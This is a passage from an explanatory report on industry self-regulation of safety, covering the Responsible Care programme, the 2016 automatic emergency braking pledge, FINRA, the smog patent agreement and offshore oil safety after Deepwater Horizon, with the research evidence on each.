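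The evidence for the fall after 1989 comes from many more accidents, but the fall could have had other causes, such as people forgetting Bhopal. Barnett and King tested this by adding the time since the disaster to their model, and it explained little. They also compared accidents at association members with accidents elsewhere, allowing for differences between years. Before Responsible Care, a member's accident cost other companies about 1.2 percentage points more than a non-member's did, but afterwards that difference disappeared. Fading public concern would not easily explain why members' accidents in particular became less damaging to other companies.

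Companies in the programme were no better protected than those outside it. When a member had an accident, the whole industry benefited from the milder reaction. This brings back the free-rider problem, since a company could stay out and enjoy the same protection. Barnett and King do not know why so many joined anyway. One suggestion is that chemical companies are often each other's customers, so a large one can press its suppliers to join.

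The researchers say they are agnostic about whether losses of about 1 per cent persuaded executives to set up the programme, and they think companies were more afraid of what another large accident might do. The study is therefore better evidence that contagion existed than that it caused the cooperation.

### The codes, and who had to follow them

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. Companies had to take part to remain members. In the late 1990s, the association's roughly 180 members were a small minority of US chemical companies but made most of the industry's output.

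The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community awareness and emergency response, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing leaks, fires and explosions), employee health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship (helping customers and suppliers handle chemicals safely).

Almost all of this concerned what companies should do rather than what they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production line or using less paper in its offices.

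Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody from outside had to check it. The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its directors described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist inside. Antitrust law was part of the reason for this weak enforcement.

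The community code came first. Under it, companies gave thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials on emergency plans, while the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his old fears about it, although he still expected accidents. If enough people felt that way, the next leak would alarm them less, which may be how the programme reduced contagion.

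Fishermen can restore their stocks only by catching fewer fish, but a trade association can improve its industry's reputation without making any plants safer. King and Lenox suspected that this had happened in the chemical industry.

### Whether Canada started before Bhopal

Canadian chemical makers had a Responsible Care programme before American ones did. If they were already bearing its costs before the Bhopal disaster in December 1984, the usual account of the programme as a response to Bhopal would be wrong, and the claim that rival firms cooperate on safety only after a visible disaster might be wrong too.

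The available dates are too imprecise to settle whether the companies began cooperating before Bhopal. In their case study of the Canadian programme, Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop say that it began in the mid-1980s, which could mean just before the disaster or just after. A statement of principles from before the disaster would not settle the question either if it required nothing of the companies.

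Even firm evidence that the Canadian industry began cooperating on safety before Bhopal would not make Canada a clear counterexample. In November 1979 a train carrying chlorine derailed in Mississauga, Ontario, and more than 200,000 people had to leave their homes. Feared harm counts towards a visible disaster, so the industry had arguably had one already, although the public may have blamed the railway. The case therefore does not refute the claim that cooperation requires a visible disaster, but mainly because it is so hard to classify.

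The American programme also took much longer to appear than INPO did. It came almost five years after Bhopal, with only some work on community relations soon after the disaster. Over that long a gap, a steady loss of public trust may explain the timing just as well as the disaster does. Nash found that US trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves. An industry can get such a reputation from years of pollution as well as from a disaster.

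### Members' emissions

Researchers can test whether Responsible Care changed what companies did because large US plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies up to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

The researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that companies must legally report, because some chemicals are far more harmful per pound than others. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol (rubbing alcohol), so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far above or below the prediction its actual emissions were.

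The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals. (King and Lenox measured how well known they were by asking business students whether they recognised the names.) Members also tended to be dirtier than other companies in the same line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members.

Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry during these years, so most of the companies being compared were getting cleaner. After 1989, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 points for members. Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it and put more pressure on them than on its members.

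The evidence that members improved more slowly is not very secure. King and Lenox also ran a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself over time and so removes any permanent differences between companies. The estimate for members was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so the model had little data for estimating the effect of membership. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

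### A second study of pollution

The main difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems were the most eager to join, they might have improved slowly with or without the programme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant.

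Gamper-Rabindran and Finger illustrate this with Dow Chemical in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier working paper from the same project. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing there has changed. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar plants outside the programme should give a fairer estimate of the effect of membership.

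They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent non-member plant. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so a typical member plant was roughly four years behind where it would otherwise have been. Pollution intensity, which adjusts for the size of a plant's operations, was 15.1 per cent higher at member plants.

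The Dow argument depends on cleaner methods not spreading from New Jersey to Louisiana. If they did spread, member plants would look cleaner than the programme had made them, so this error would not explain the result. The study also uses membership of the trade association before 1989 to predict participation, and this instrument is more open to doubt. Long-standing members may have had older plants that were harder to clean up, and the model's control for past pollution may not fully account for that.

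The two studies differ on how badly the programme did, but neither found that it reduced members' emissions.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

Cutting emissions was only one of the programme's aims. Because Bhopal was an accident, the programme's effect on accidents also matters. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined 304 accidents at US chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, each of which killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

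Members had 1.59 accidents a year for every 100 plants, while non-members had 1.12. But members tended to run larger and more hazardous plants, so the useful comparison is with the number of accidents they would have had outside the programme.

To estimate this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a different instrument, the share of a company's emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to control those pollutants, so a company with a large share had to spend the money anyway and could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. The control equipment burns or absorbs waste gases, so it should not prevent accidents such as falls or burst tanks.

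They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. For accidents linked to the safety codes, such as leaks, fires and explosions, they estimated a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants, or about 86 per cent.

These numbers are too large to take at face value. The model implies that, outside the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100, almost four times the rate at actual non-member plants. It also implies a rate of 6.70 for accidents of the kinds linked to the codes, which is impossible because those accidents are a subset of the total. The main estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard, and the estimate for fatal accidents is not significant.

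When the researchers instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100. Even this smaller estimate implies that members avoided more than a quarter of the accidents they would otherwise have had. Responsible Care probably prevented some accidents, but nobody knows how many.

### Why safety might improve when pollution did not

The accident and pollution results look contradictory because the same companies followed both sets of codes. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by what each kind of improvement costs a company and what the company gets in return.

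Serious accidents are expensive for the company that has them. It loses equipment and production, faces claims from the injured and pays more for insurance. Managers can also prevent some accidents fairly cheaply by giving safety more attention. Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring plants to audit their own safety and chief executives to sign the annual reports. At regional meetings, executives of leading companies put pressure on companies that were lagging.

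Cutting routine emissions often requires new equipment or a redesigned process, and the company may gain little from it. Several chemicals on the federal reporting list were not otherwise regulated, so releasing less of them did not reduce a company's fines. In terms of the two-firm game above, many safety measures may have been worth adopting without any penalty once somebody drew attention to them, but much pollution control was not.

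Contagion probably had the same effect. An explosion makes the news and has an obvious culprit, so other companies have a reason to care about it. A chimney that releases slightly too much pollution every day seldom makes the news, even if it eventually does more harm. An industry that cooperates to protect its reputation will therefore probably work hardest on the dangers that people notice.

### Poor performers and the value of cover

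Responsible Care's weak enforcement worried critics from early on. Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, identified problems of collective action in the programme. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discussed two such problems besides free riding: adverse selection, in which the firms keenest to join are those with the most to hide, and moral hazard, in which firms make less effort after joining because membership reduces the pressure on them.

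An example shows how checks could help with both. Suppose membership is worth 2 to a careful company and 3 to a careless one, which needs the good name more. Following the codes would cost the careful company 1 and the careless one 4. If nobody checks, both can join and skip the work, and the careless company gains more. If auditors expel companies that skip it, the careful company still gains 1 by joining and complying, but the careless one stays out because it would lose 1.

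If careless companies were expelled, outsiders would learn something useful from membership. But an expelled company is still in business, and its next explosion can still damage the whole industry. Expulsion only helps if being outside also hurts the company, as it did for utilities that needed nuclear insurance.

The evidence suggests that companies joined Responsible Care to deflect criticism, but it is incomplete. King and Lenox found that members were dirtier than average. However, if the programme had mainly protected polluters, one might expect more of them to have joined and cleaner companies to have left, and neither happened between 1991 and 1996. Some dirtier companies may have joined to learn from others. King and Lenox also consider whether members only looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more accurately.

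King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge individual firms. Such penalties are hard to arrange. Chemical makers are among the most closely measured companies in the country, and King and Lenox doubted that anyone could have done a similar study of most other industries.

### Adding outside checks

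The association eventually tightened the programme. Barnett and King attribute this partly to articles reporting that members had not reduced their pollution. When The Duke Chronicle covered Lenox's research in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the association's Terry Yosie replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party checks.

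From 2005, members had to be certified by independent auditors. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 to see whether certification reduced accidents. They compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same years. For example, if accidents had fallen by three per 100 plants among members and by two among non-members, they would have credited certification with a reduction of one per 100.

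They found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could be hard to detect, and members may already have made the easiest changes. An auditor may also be able to confirm that a company has a good management system without making its plants any safer. The result is a reason not to assume that outside certification was all the programme had been missing.

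The Responsible Care programme has lasted. 3E, a trade publication, attributed the association's 2023 safety results to more than 35 years of the programme, which includes audits and yearly performance figures.

### When firms keep their promises

Government inspectors may matter more than auditors the industry arranges itself. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short studied US facilities that had committed to look for and report their own violations. On average, these facilities went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But Toffel and Short found the improvement only among facilities that already had good compliance records.

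The same researchers also studied US plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked when companies that had promised to regulate themselves did so. Companies kept their promises more often when inspectors were watching them and their competitors closely. Companies with poor compliance records were again less likely to keep them.

The companies most likely to cause the next disaster are also the least likely to reform voluntarily, which is a problem for an industry trying to protect a shared reputation. Threatening these companies may not help much either. In the Clean Air Act study, companies that promised to regulate themselves under an explicit threat of penalties were less likely to follow through than companies that promised without one.

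## The threat of regulation: car makers and stockbrokers

Firms may also cooperate on safety to avoid stricter government rules, and they can face that threat even when there has been no accident. If the threat alone can produce lasting cooperation, the disasters at Three Mile Island and Bhopal may have mattered mainly because they made new laws more likely.

### What a firm will pay to avoid a law

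*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats a new regulation like a new competitor trying to enter a market. Consumers who want stricter rules have to organise and lobby for them, which takes time and money. If firms clean up enough voluntarily, a law would add too little to justify that effort, so consumers don't lobby for one.

Suppose new rules would cost a firm 10 and have a 40 per cent chance of passing. The firm's expected cost is 4. If joint action by the industry cuts the chance to 10 per cent, the expected cost falls to 1. The firm will therefore pay up to 3 for its share of the joint action.

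The industry would rather pay less. In the table below, it can choose how strict to make its joint standard, and a stricter standard does more to satisfy the public.

| Joint standard | Cost of the standard | Chance of rules | Expected cost of rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 25% | 2.5 | 3 |
| Moderate | 1 | 15% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Strict | 2 | 10% | 1 | 3 |

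The firm does best with the moderate standard. The strict standard is better for the firm than no standard, but moving from moderate to strict costs another 1 and saves only 0.5. The strict standard might prevent many more accidents, but that affects the firm's choice only if preventing them also makes a law less likely.

Joint effort should also decline as the threat of regulation does. If an election cuts the chance of rules to 5 per cent, joint action can save the firm at most 0.5, and the moderate standard is no longer worth its cost. The exception is a change the firm has already paid for and can't easily undo, such as a redesigned product.

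Some evidence supports the theory. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups. This measure is imperfect because conservationists can also put pressure on companies through lawsuits and bad publicity.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined, so firms that want to avoid a law have a reason to persuade the others to join.

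### The braking pledge of 2016

In March 2016, 20 car makers with more than 99 per cent of the US market promised to make automatic emergency braking a standard feature. These systems use cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, and brake if the driver doesn't. Until then, most buyers had to pay extra. On one Subaru model, the system came in a $2,895 package.

The government was closely involved from the start. In September 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, challenged the industry to act. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, ten companies committed at once and left the timetable for later meetings.

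The car makers had reason to expect a rule eventually. In October 2015 NHTSA agreed to start work on a braking requirement for heavy trucks, and in January 2016 three consumer groups petitioned for one covering cars. Federal accident investigators had publicly criticised NHTSA for moving too slowly. NHTSA's administrator, Mark Rosekind, said regulation remained an option.

But regulation was not very close. NHTSA said it would "realistically" take until 2025 to put a mandate in place, according to *Automakers, safety officials make crash avoidance systems standard by 2022*. The companies also had commercial reasons to fit the brakes, since NHTSA was adding them to its safety ratings and IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports were recommending them to buyers.

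Minutes of the private talks suggest that the companies pushed fairly hard for lenient terms. According to an Associated Press report in Claims Journal (2016), negotiators discussed accepting systems that slowed a car by as little as 5 mph and letting each company exempt 5 per cent of its vehicles. They agreed to start any discussion of a deadline from the latest date any company had offered.

The final terms were similar. According to IIHS (2016), a system had to cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A system could therefore pass if it slowed a car from 25 mph to 15 mph before it hit the one in front. The companies had until September 2022 to equip at least 95 per cent of vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds (3.9 tonnes), and until September 2025 to include those up to 10,000 pounds.

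The theory predicts a standard this low. Any agreement that needs the consent of 20 companies would probably also set a low standard, because the most reluctant company can hold out for easier terms.

In January 2017 NHTSA denied the consumer groups' petition. It argued in the Federal Register (2017) that the pledge and the safety ratings would together produce the same benefits as a rule, perhaps three years sooner, and that its staff had more urgent rules to write. The petitioners had objected that nobody could enforce a pledge. NHTSA replied that it would monitor the companies and could still write a rule later.

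So the pledge helped prevent a rule, at least for a time. It is less clear that the companies made it for that reason. NHTSA had wanted the pledge because it found its own procedures slow, and the agency might not have written a rule in those years anyway.

### Ten years of compliance

Each company had to report its progress every year until it met the target, and NHTSA and IIHS published each company's results. In the first count, for 2017 models, four of the 20 had made the brakes standard on more than half of their vehicles. A year later, ten had done so, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*.

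Four companies had met the full target by 2019, three years early, and ten had by 2020. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) put the total at 15, and its *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reported that all 20 had complied. The slowest companies moved quickly at the end. Stellantis went from 43 to 96 per cent in the second-to-last year, and in the final year General Motors went from 73 to 98 per cent and Porsche from 70 to 96.

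A loophole in the target let companies count heavier vehicles together with their cars. In 2023 General Motors already met the combined target with automatic braking on only 6 per cent of its heavier pickups and vans. Stellantis was the last company to meet the target, and on 2 December 2026 IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that the pledge was complete.

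The companies therefore kept bearing costs for ten years, which makes the pledge durable. They continued after NHTSA refused the petition and after an administration that wanted fewer regulations took office two days later. In 2020 NHTSA was still praising the voluntary approach as faster than regulation. This is hard to explain with the simple theory. Published comparisons and safety ratings probably helped, and a company that has redesigned a model around a new sensor has little reason to remove it.

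Some of these cars would have had automatic brakes without any pledge. NHTSA notes in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that two earlier features, electronic stability control and rear-visibility systems, reached only about 70 per cent of vehicles while they were part of its ratings programme. Automatic braking reached about 90 per cent of new vehicles in 2022. The 20-point gap gives a rough idea of what the pledge added, although the features differ in cost and appeal to buyers.

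### Fewer rear-end crashes

The best evidence on whether the brakes work comes from another joint project, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which car makers and NHTSA set up in 2018. It combines the companies' equipment records with police reports. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it as an independent third party, and 11 car makers now take part.

The researchers compare crashes that the braking system might prevent with crashes it could not, such as being hit from behind. They can't just count crashes because they don't know how far each car was driven. Suppose cars without the system hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. If the figure for cars with the system is 51, the system has prevented about 49 per cent of crashes into the vehicle in front.

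PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates that automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49.1 per cent, and those in which someone had a moderate or worse injury by 55.3 per cent. It estimates that automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists cut crashes with them by only 8.5 per cent. PARTS knew only whether a car was built with the system, and some drivers may have switched it off.

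The systems have also improved. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports a 46 per cent reduction for models from 2015 to 2017 and a 52 per cent reduction for those from 2021 to 2023. The pledge did not require this improvement, but IIHS had meanwhile introduced harder tests that companies had to pass to earn its safety awards.

The pledge has a much smaller effect than the brakes themselves. In 2016 IIHS predicted that the pledge would prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, and it later raised the figures to 42,000 and 20,000. Even the higher crash estimate equals only about 2.5 per cent of the roughly 1.7 million rear-end crashes in the US each year. Cars stay on the road for many years, so a promise about new ones takes a long time to change the fleet.

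### The federal rule

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles, and NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024. It explained that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at speeds above 25 mph, which was the highest speed in the pledge's tests. The rule requires cars to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 62 mph and to brake for pedestrians in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. Large car makers had until September 2029 to comply.

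The industry's main trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the rule in federal court in January 2025 (*Petition for Review*, 2025). According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold that February so that the government could review the rule.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline from 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). It said that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in poor light. The 2029 deadline still stands for now, and the public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

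Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that 90 per cent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. This does not refute NHTSA's argument, because a system can meet the pledge and still fall far short of the rule.

The companies readily accepted a weak standard and then challenged a strong one in court, much as the theory predicts. The pledge may also have delayed the stronger standard. If NHTSA had granted the petition in 2017 and the process had taken eight years, a requirement would have taken effect around 2025. But it would probably have been less demanding than the 2024 rule, because the technology was less mature. Nobody has worked out whether getting modest brakes sooner was worth a possible delay in better ones.

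### No single crash

NHTSA's chronology leading up to the pledge lists research notices, petitions and changes to its ratings, but no particular crash. Rear-end collisions killed about 1,700 people a year and injured half a million. These deaths happened a few at a time, in thousands of separate places, and most people blamed drivers for them. They were not a visible disaster by the definition used here.

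The industry was under pressure for other reasons. In 2014 General Motors had recalled millions of cars for a faulty ignition switch that it eventually linked to 124 deaths, and exploding Takata airbags had led to even larger recalls. These scandals embarrassed both NHTSA and the companies, and may have made them more eager to announce something. But the scandals concerned defective parts, and neither was a sudden event.

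The pledge is therefore a counterexample, though not a very strong one, to the claim that rival firms cooperate on safety only after a visible disaster. A regulator and a group of insurers organised the cooperation, and each company made its promise in a separate letter. The companies had to do little together after that. PARTS is closer to real joint work, because competitors pool their records, and it has lasted more than five years. But NHTSA is a partner in PARTS too, and sharing data costs a car maker much less than fitting brakes.

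### Stockbrokers and the Maloney Act

American stockbrokers have a much more powerful self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It protects investors' money rather than their lives, but it also has to make competitors pay for good conduct. Some AI developers now want a similar body.

The stockbrokers' case does begin with a disaster. Share prices collapsed in October 1929 and by 1932 had fallen by almost nine-tenths. Congress responded with new securities laws and in 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce them. The stock exchanges already had rules for their members, but thousands of brokers traded "over the counter", directly with one another, and the SEC was too small to supervise them all.

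The Maloney Act of 1938 let these brokers form associations that would register with the SEC and discipline their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939, a decade after the crash. By then Congress had made it clear that the alternative was direct federal supervision. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC when the Act passed, compared the government's role to keeping a shotgun behind the door.

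The Act also dealt with free riding by letting NASD forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers normally gave one another. Outsiders therefore had to pay the same prices as the public and could hardly make a living as dealers. Without the statute, competitors who agreed to withhold these discounts would have risked prosecution under antitrust law. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every broker that deals with the public.

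The SEC supervises the arrangement closely. It must approve most new rules, it can change existing ones, and it hears appeals from members who think their punishment is unfair.

This supervision did not prevent a serious scandal. NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted one price for buying a share and a higher one for selling it, and kept the difference. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers in most of the large Nasdaq shares they studied almost never used odd eighths, such as 20⅛ or 20⅜. This kept the gap between the two prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid the dealers at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth.

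The Justice Department concluded in 1996 that dealers had enforced this convention by harassing those who broke it. Dealers who know one another well enough to discipline a cheat can also punish a competitor for offering customers a better price. The department settled with 24 firms, which did not admit wrongdoing, and investors later won about $1 billion in settlements. The SEC found that NASD had failed to police its own market. NASD had to separate its regulatory arm from the market and spend another $100 million on enforcement.

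FINRA was formed in 2007, when NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It writes rules, tests and registers brokers, inspects firms, imposes fines, and can bar people from the business. Unlike an expelled chemical company, a stockbroker whom FINRA expels generally has to stop trading with the public, because the law requires membership.

Congress gives FINRA that power, and the courts may limit its use. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review first.

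FINRA's record is mixed even with these powers. NASD and FINRA repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering the largest investment fraud in American history. Madoff ran the fraud through an advisory business that was mostly outside their authority. The SEC had authority over that business and received several detailed tips, but it missed the fraud too.

### The smog agreement

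In the early 1950s, scientists traced much of the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust. The car makers began a joint research programme in 1953, and two years later they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charging one another. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of using this apparent cooperation on safety to delay the controls.

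According to the government, the companies had agreed that none would install a new device before the others were ready. This removed the usual reward for inventing one first. It also meant that regulators could not point to one company's clean car as proof that the rest could build one.

In 1964 the car makers said they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California law required controls about a year after state officials had approved at least two suitable devices, and that June the officials approved four, all from outside suppliers. The car makers then said they could fit their own controls to the 1966 models.

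The companies settled in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court ruled on whether they had conspired. They agreed not to restrain competition in developing pollution controls and gave up the patent-sharing agreement. The alleged promise to wait for one another is much harder to defend than joint research, which is not suspicious in itself, or patent sharing, which might have spread good devices faster.

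In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Engineers from the three companies had met legitimately to discuss the technology, but the companies also agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel.

The smog and braking agreements both involved nearly the whole American car industry, a common standard and a common timetable. But the braking pledge set only a minimum, so Tesla, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes were free to meet it three years early. The smog agreement, as the government described it, would have stopped any company from meeting its standard early. The car makers also negotiated the braking pledge with their regulator present, and the yearly results were public. Even so, their discussion of the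 deadline started from the slowest company's date.

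## When disaster was not enough: offshore oil and garment factories

Nuclear operators and chemical makers both organised after a disaster, but comparable shocks in offshore oil and clothing did not have comparable results, so a disaster is not always enough to bring rival firms together. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission urged American oil companies to create a body like INPO, the nuclear inspection institute, but the companies built something much weaker. Clothing brands did little together after two factory fires killed more than 360 people in 2012, then signed a binding safety agreement within weeks of a building collapse in April 2013.

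### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig above it, Transocean's Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died. The well leaked for 86 days, and estimates of the spill range from about 3.2 to 4.9 million barrels. BP had to pay at least $30 billion for the response, fines and other liabilities.

Other oil companies suffered too. The government halted deepwater drilling for several months, and insurance premiums for deepwater rigs rose by as much as 50 per cent, according to early reports. The industry therefore faced a disaster, a damaged reputation, a threat of regulation and more expensive insurance, much as the utilities had in 1979.

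The offshore oil industry had resisted safety rules for two decades. Its main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), writes safety standards and also lobbies for the industry. In 1991 the federal regulator proposed requiring every offshore operator to have a safety management system, a formal programme for finding and controlling hazards. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023) recount in *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* that the API asked to write its own standard first, and in 1993 it published a voluntary one. When the regulator tried again in 2006 and 2009, the API replied that the industry had an admirable safety record and that voluntary programmes worked best. The government made the systems compulsory in October 2010.

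Many of these companies already worked under similar rules in the North Sea, where Britain had changed its approach after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. That disaster did not persuade them to accept the same rules in the Gulf. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in US waters than in European ones.

### An INPO for oil

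*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the presidential commission's January 2011 report, proposed an industry safety institute with its own inspectors. Nuclear executives had encouraged the idea. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said that with such a body, oil companies would have shared lessons about well pressure long before the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*.

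The commissioners insisted that the institute be separate from the API. Industry officials had told them that the API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet. The government copied many of those standards into its regulations, so weak standards could also weaken the regulations.

But the commissioners doubted that INPO could simply be copied. Its inspectors visited 66 fixed sites with a small number of reactor designs, while oil companies kept moving to new places and trying new equipment. A visiting engineer from a rival might learn something commercially valuable on a rig, which was much less of a worry among utilities with similar plants. Oil executives also wanted assurance that joint safety work would not expose them to antitrust claims. And the industry ranged from global companies to small independents,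 with contractors doing much of the work, so it would be harder to organise. (Nuclear utilities had been fragmented too before 1979, however.)

Oil companies also had no equivalent of the nuclear industry's mutual insurer. Federal law capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million. The cap excluded clean-up costs and did not apply in cases such as gross negligence. Congress considered raising it to as much as $10 billion, but small operators said they could not afford the insurance, and the effort stalled. The commission mentioned mutual funds to pool the risk, but these remained a proposal.

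The government had one strong means of getting companies to join the institute. It owns the oil under federal waters and could have made membership a condition of drilling there, but it never did.

### What the oil companies built

In March 2011 the API created the Center for Offshore Safety. The table compares it with the commission's proposal.

| | The commission's proposal | The Center for Offshore Safety |
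|---|---|---|
| Control | Separate from the API | A unit of the API, which approves its board members, charter and annual plans |
| Membership | Industry-wide, possibly as a condition of drilling | Compulsory only for API members that operate offshore |
| Inspection | By the institute's staff and experts on loan from other companies | By outside auditors whom the Center accredits |
| Results | Findings shared within the industry, and scores reported to boards and insurers | Yearly totals that do not name companies |

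The former commissioners soon objected, and their report card, Oil Spill Commission Action's *Assessing Progress* (2013), called on the Center to become independent. A National Academies committee repeated the recommendation in 2016 and wanted membership to count in judging whether a company is fit to work offshore. A later committee was less concerned. National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) noted that the Center belongs to the API's technical side, apart from its lobbyists, and saves money by sharing the API's administration. Still, the API reviews everything the Center publishes. Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that the API has more influence than before the disaster because it now helps supervise companies as well as write their standards.

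Few companies joined the Center. In March 2021 its members were 11 of about 60 operators, three of about 17 drilling contractors, and four service companies. Most were large, and the National Academies put their share of production at about 60 per cent. The Center later cut its substantial annual fee to a nominal one, which attracted some smaller companies. By 2024 its members accounted for 78 per cent of hours worked offshore, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog, but Transocean, whose rig exploded in 2010, was not a member.

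A company loses little by not joining the Center, because the Center makes its guidance available to everyone. Its director defended this policy in 2016, telling Oil & Gas Journal that essentially every required audit had used the Center's tools, whether or not the company was a member. That wide use is an achievement, but it depends on a federal rule that requires operators to have their safety systems audited every three years. Since 2013, the auditors have had to come from independent, accredited firms. The first round of audits had used such different methods that the regulator could not tell whether many of the systems worked.

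Later audits were more useful. The third round, completed about ten years after the blowout, showed progress but uneven commitment. *Analysis of 4th Cycle SEMS Audits and CAPs* (2024), from the federal offshore safety regulator BSEE, covered audits up to late 2023 and still recommended changing the regulation to close gaps in performance. Operators must submit plans to correct what the auditors find, but the plans need not address the underlying cause.

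### Three deaths out of twelve

The Center's published results can give a misleading picture of offshore safety. Its first yearly report, on members' operations in 2013, showed no deaths, no losses of well control and no large spills. *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (Green, 2015), published on the API's website, presented these results as a sign of progress. One year without a disaster is weak evidence of progress, since such years were also normal before 2010.

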